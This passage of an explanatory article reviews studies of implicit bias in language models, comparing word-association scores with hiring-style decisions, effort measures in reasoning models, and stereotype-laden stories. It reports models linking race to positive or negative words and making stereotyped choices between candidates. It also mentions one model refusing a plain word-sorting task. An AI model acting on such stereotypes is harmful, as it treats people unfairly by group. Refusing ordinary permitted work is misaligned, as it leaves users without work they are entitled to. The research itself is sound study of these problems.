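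If Julia gets six family words and one work word, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. Zero means no pattern, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. GPT-4 correctly declined to guess on 98 percent of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a standard bias benchmark, but in one run of the new test it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, were among the models that most strongly linked a Dutch street slang to names typical of people with a migration background.

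### Associations compared with decisions

Bai and colleagues tested models' decisions as well as their word associations. In one example, a model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations.

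For GPT-4, a one-unit increase in the association score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. If the probability were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be 73 percent at a score of 1. Scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models predicted GPT-4's decisions less well, but this comparison is slightly unfair to embeddings because GPT-4's own were not available.

Two features of the design probably strengthened the relationship. The decisions copied the content of the association test, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 also did both tasks in a single prompt, so it had already written "wedding" next to "Julia" when it chose who should lead the workshop, which may have made a consistent decision more likely. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 was less biased, and it approved of women studying science almost as readily (91 percent)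 as of women studying the humanities (100 percent).

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested associations and decisions separately and found almost no relationship between them. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. To measure associations, it had eight recent models divide 100 points among schools or universities of different status for each surname. Elite surnames received more high-status points than common ones in seven models, with differences ranging from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also received more high-status points than equally unfamiliar rare surnames in all eight models, so rarity can't explain the result. Most tests of names in static embeddings lack this control.

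The same models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate's surname varied while the qualifications stayed the same. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a nominally significant advantage for elite surnames, and it had one of the weakest associations. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

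With so few models, that correlation is very imprecise. Any correlation would also have been hard to detect, because the effects on decisions were nearly all close to zero and so varied little. The stronger evidence is that a model can have a very large association without that association affecting its scores for candidates.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 two people and two roles, with little other information to distinguish the people, so a stereotype could determine the choice. Abdullah X provided four kinds of relevant evidence about the candidates. An association may matter most when a decision-maker must choose between people without good information about them. A study could test this by varying the amount of evidence while keeping the models and names the same.

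A language model's association score is also less stable than that of a static embedding, whose vectors never change. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), letting models reason step by step before answering reduced bias on association tests by up to 91 percent in some settings. The effect was different for associations that don't concern social groups. A score measured without reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to the decisions the same model makes with reasoning, and vice versa.

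In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured effort instead of answers by counting the tokens that five reasoning models generated before answering, much as the IAT measures response times. They told the models to sort words from the ten original WEATs by a rule, such as "men go with career" or the reverse. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average when the rule went against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on the tests of race and gender, and it often wrote that the task concerned bias or refused to do it.

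These results show that the old associations can affect how a model processes a task, but not that they affect decisions about people, because the models were only following a sorting rule. Lee and Lai suggest that the extra effort could make reasoning worse in cases that go against a stereotype, but they did not test this.

A good score on a bias test can also be misleading. In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 language models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added. They asked 247 people in the UK to judge which associations were harmful. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had almost perfect results on the BBQ bias benchmark, but every model produced at least 20 associations that the raters considered harmful. In stories by 12 of the models,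 Jewish characters worked in finance at least twice as often as characters in general.
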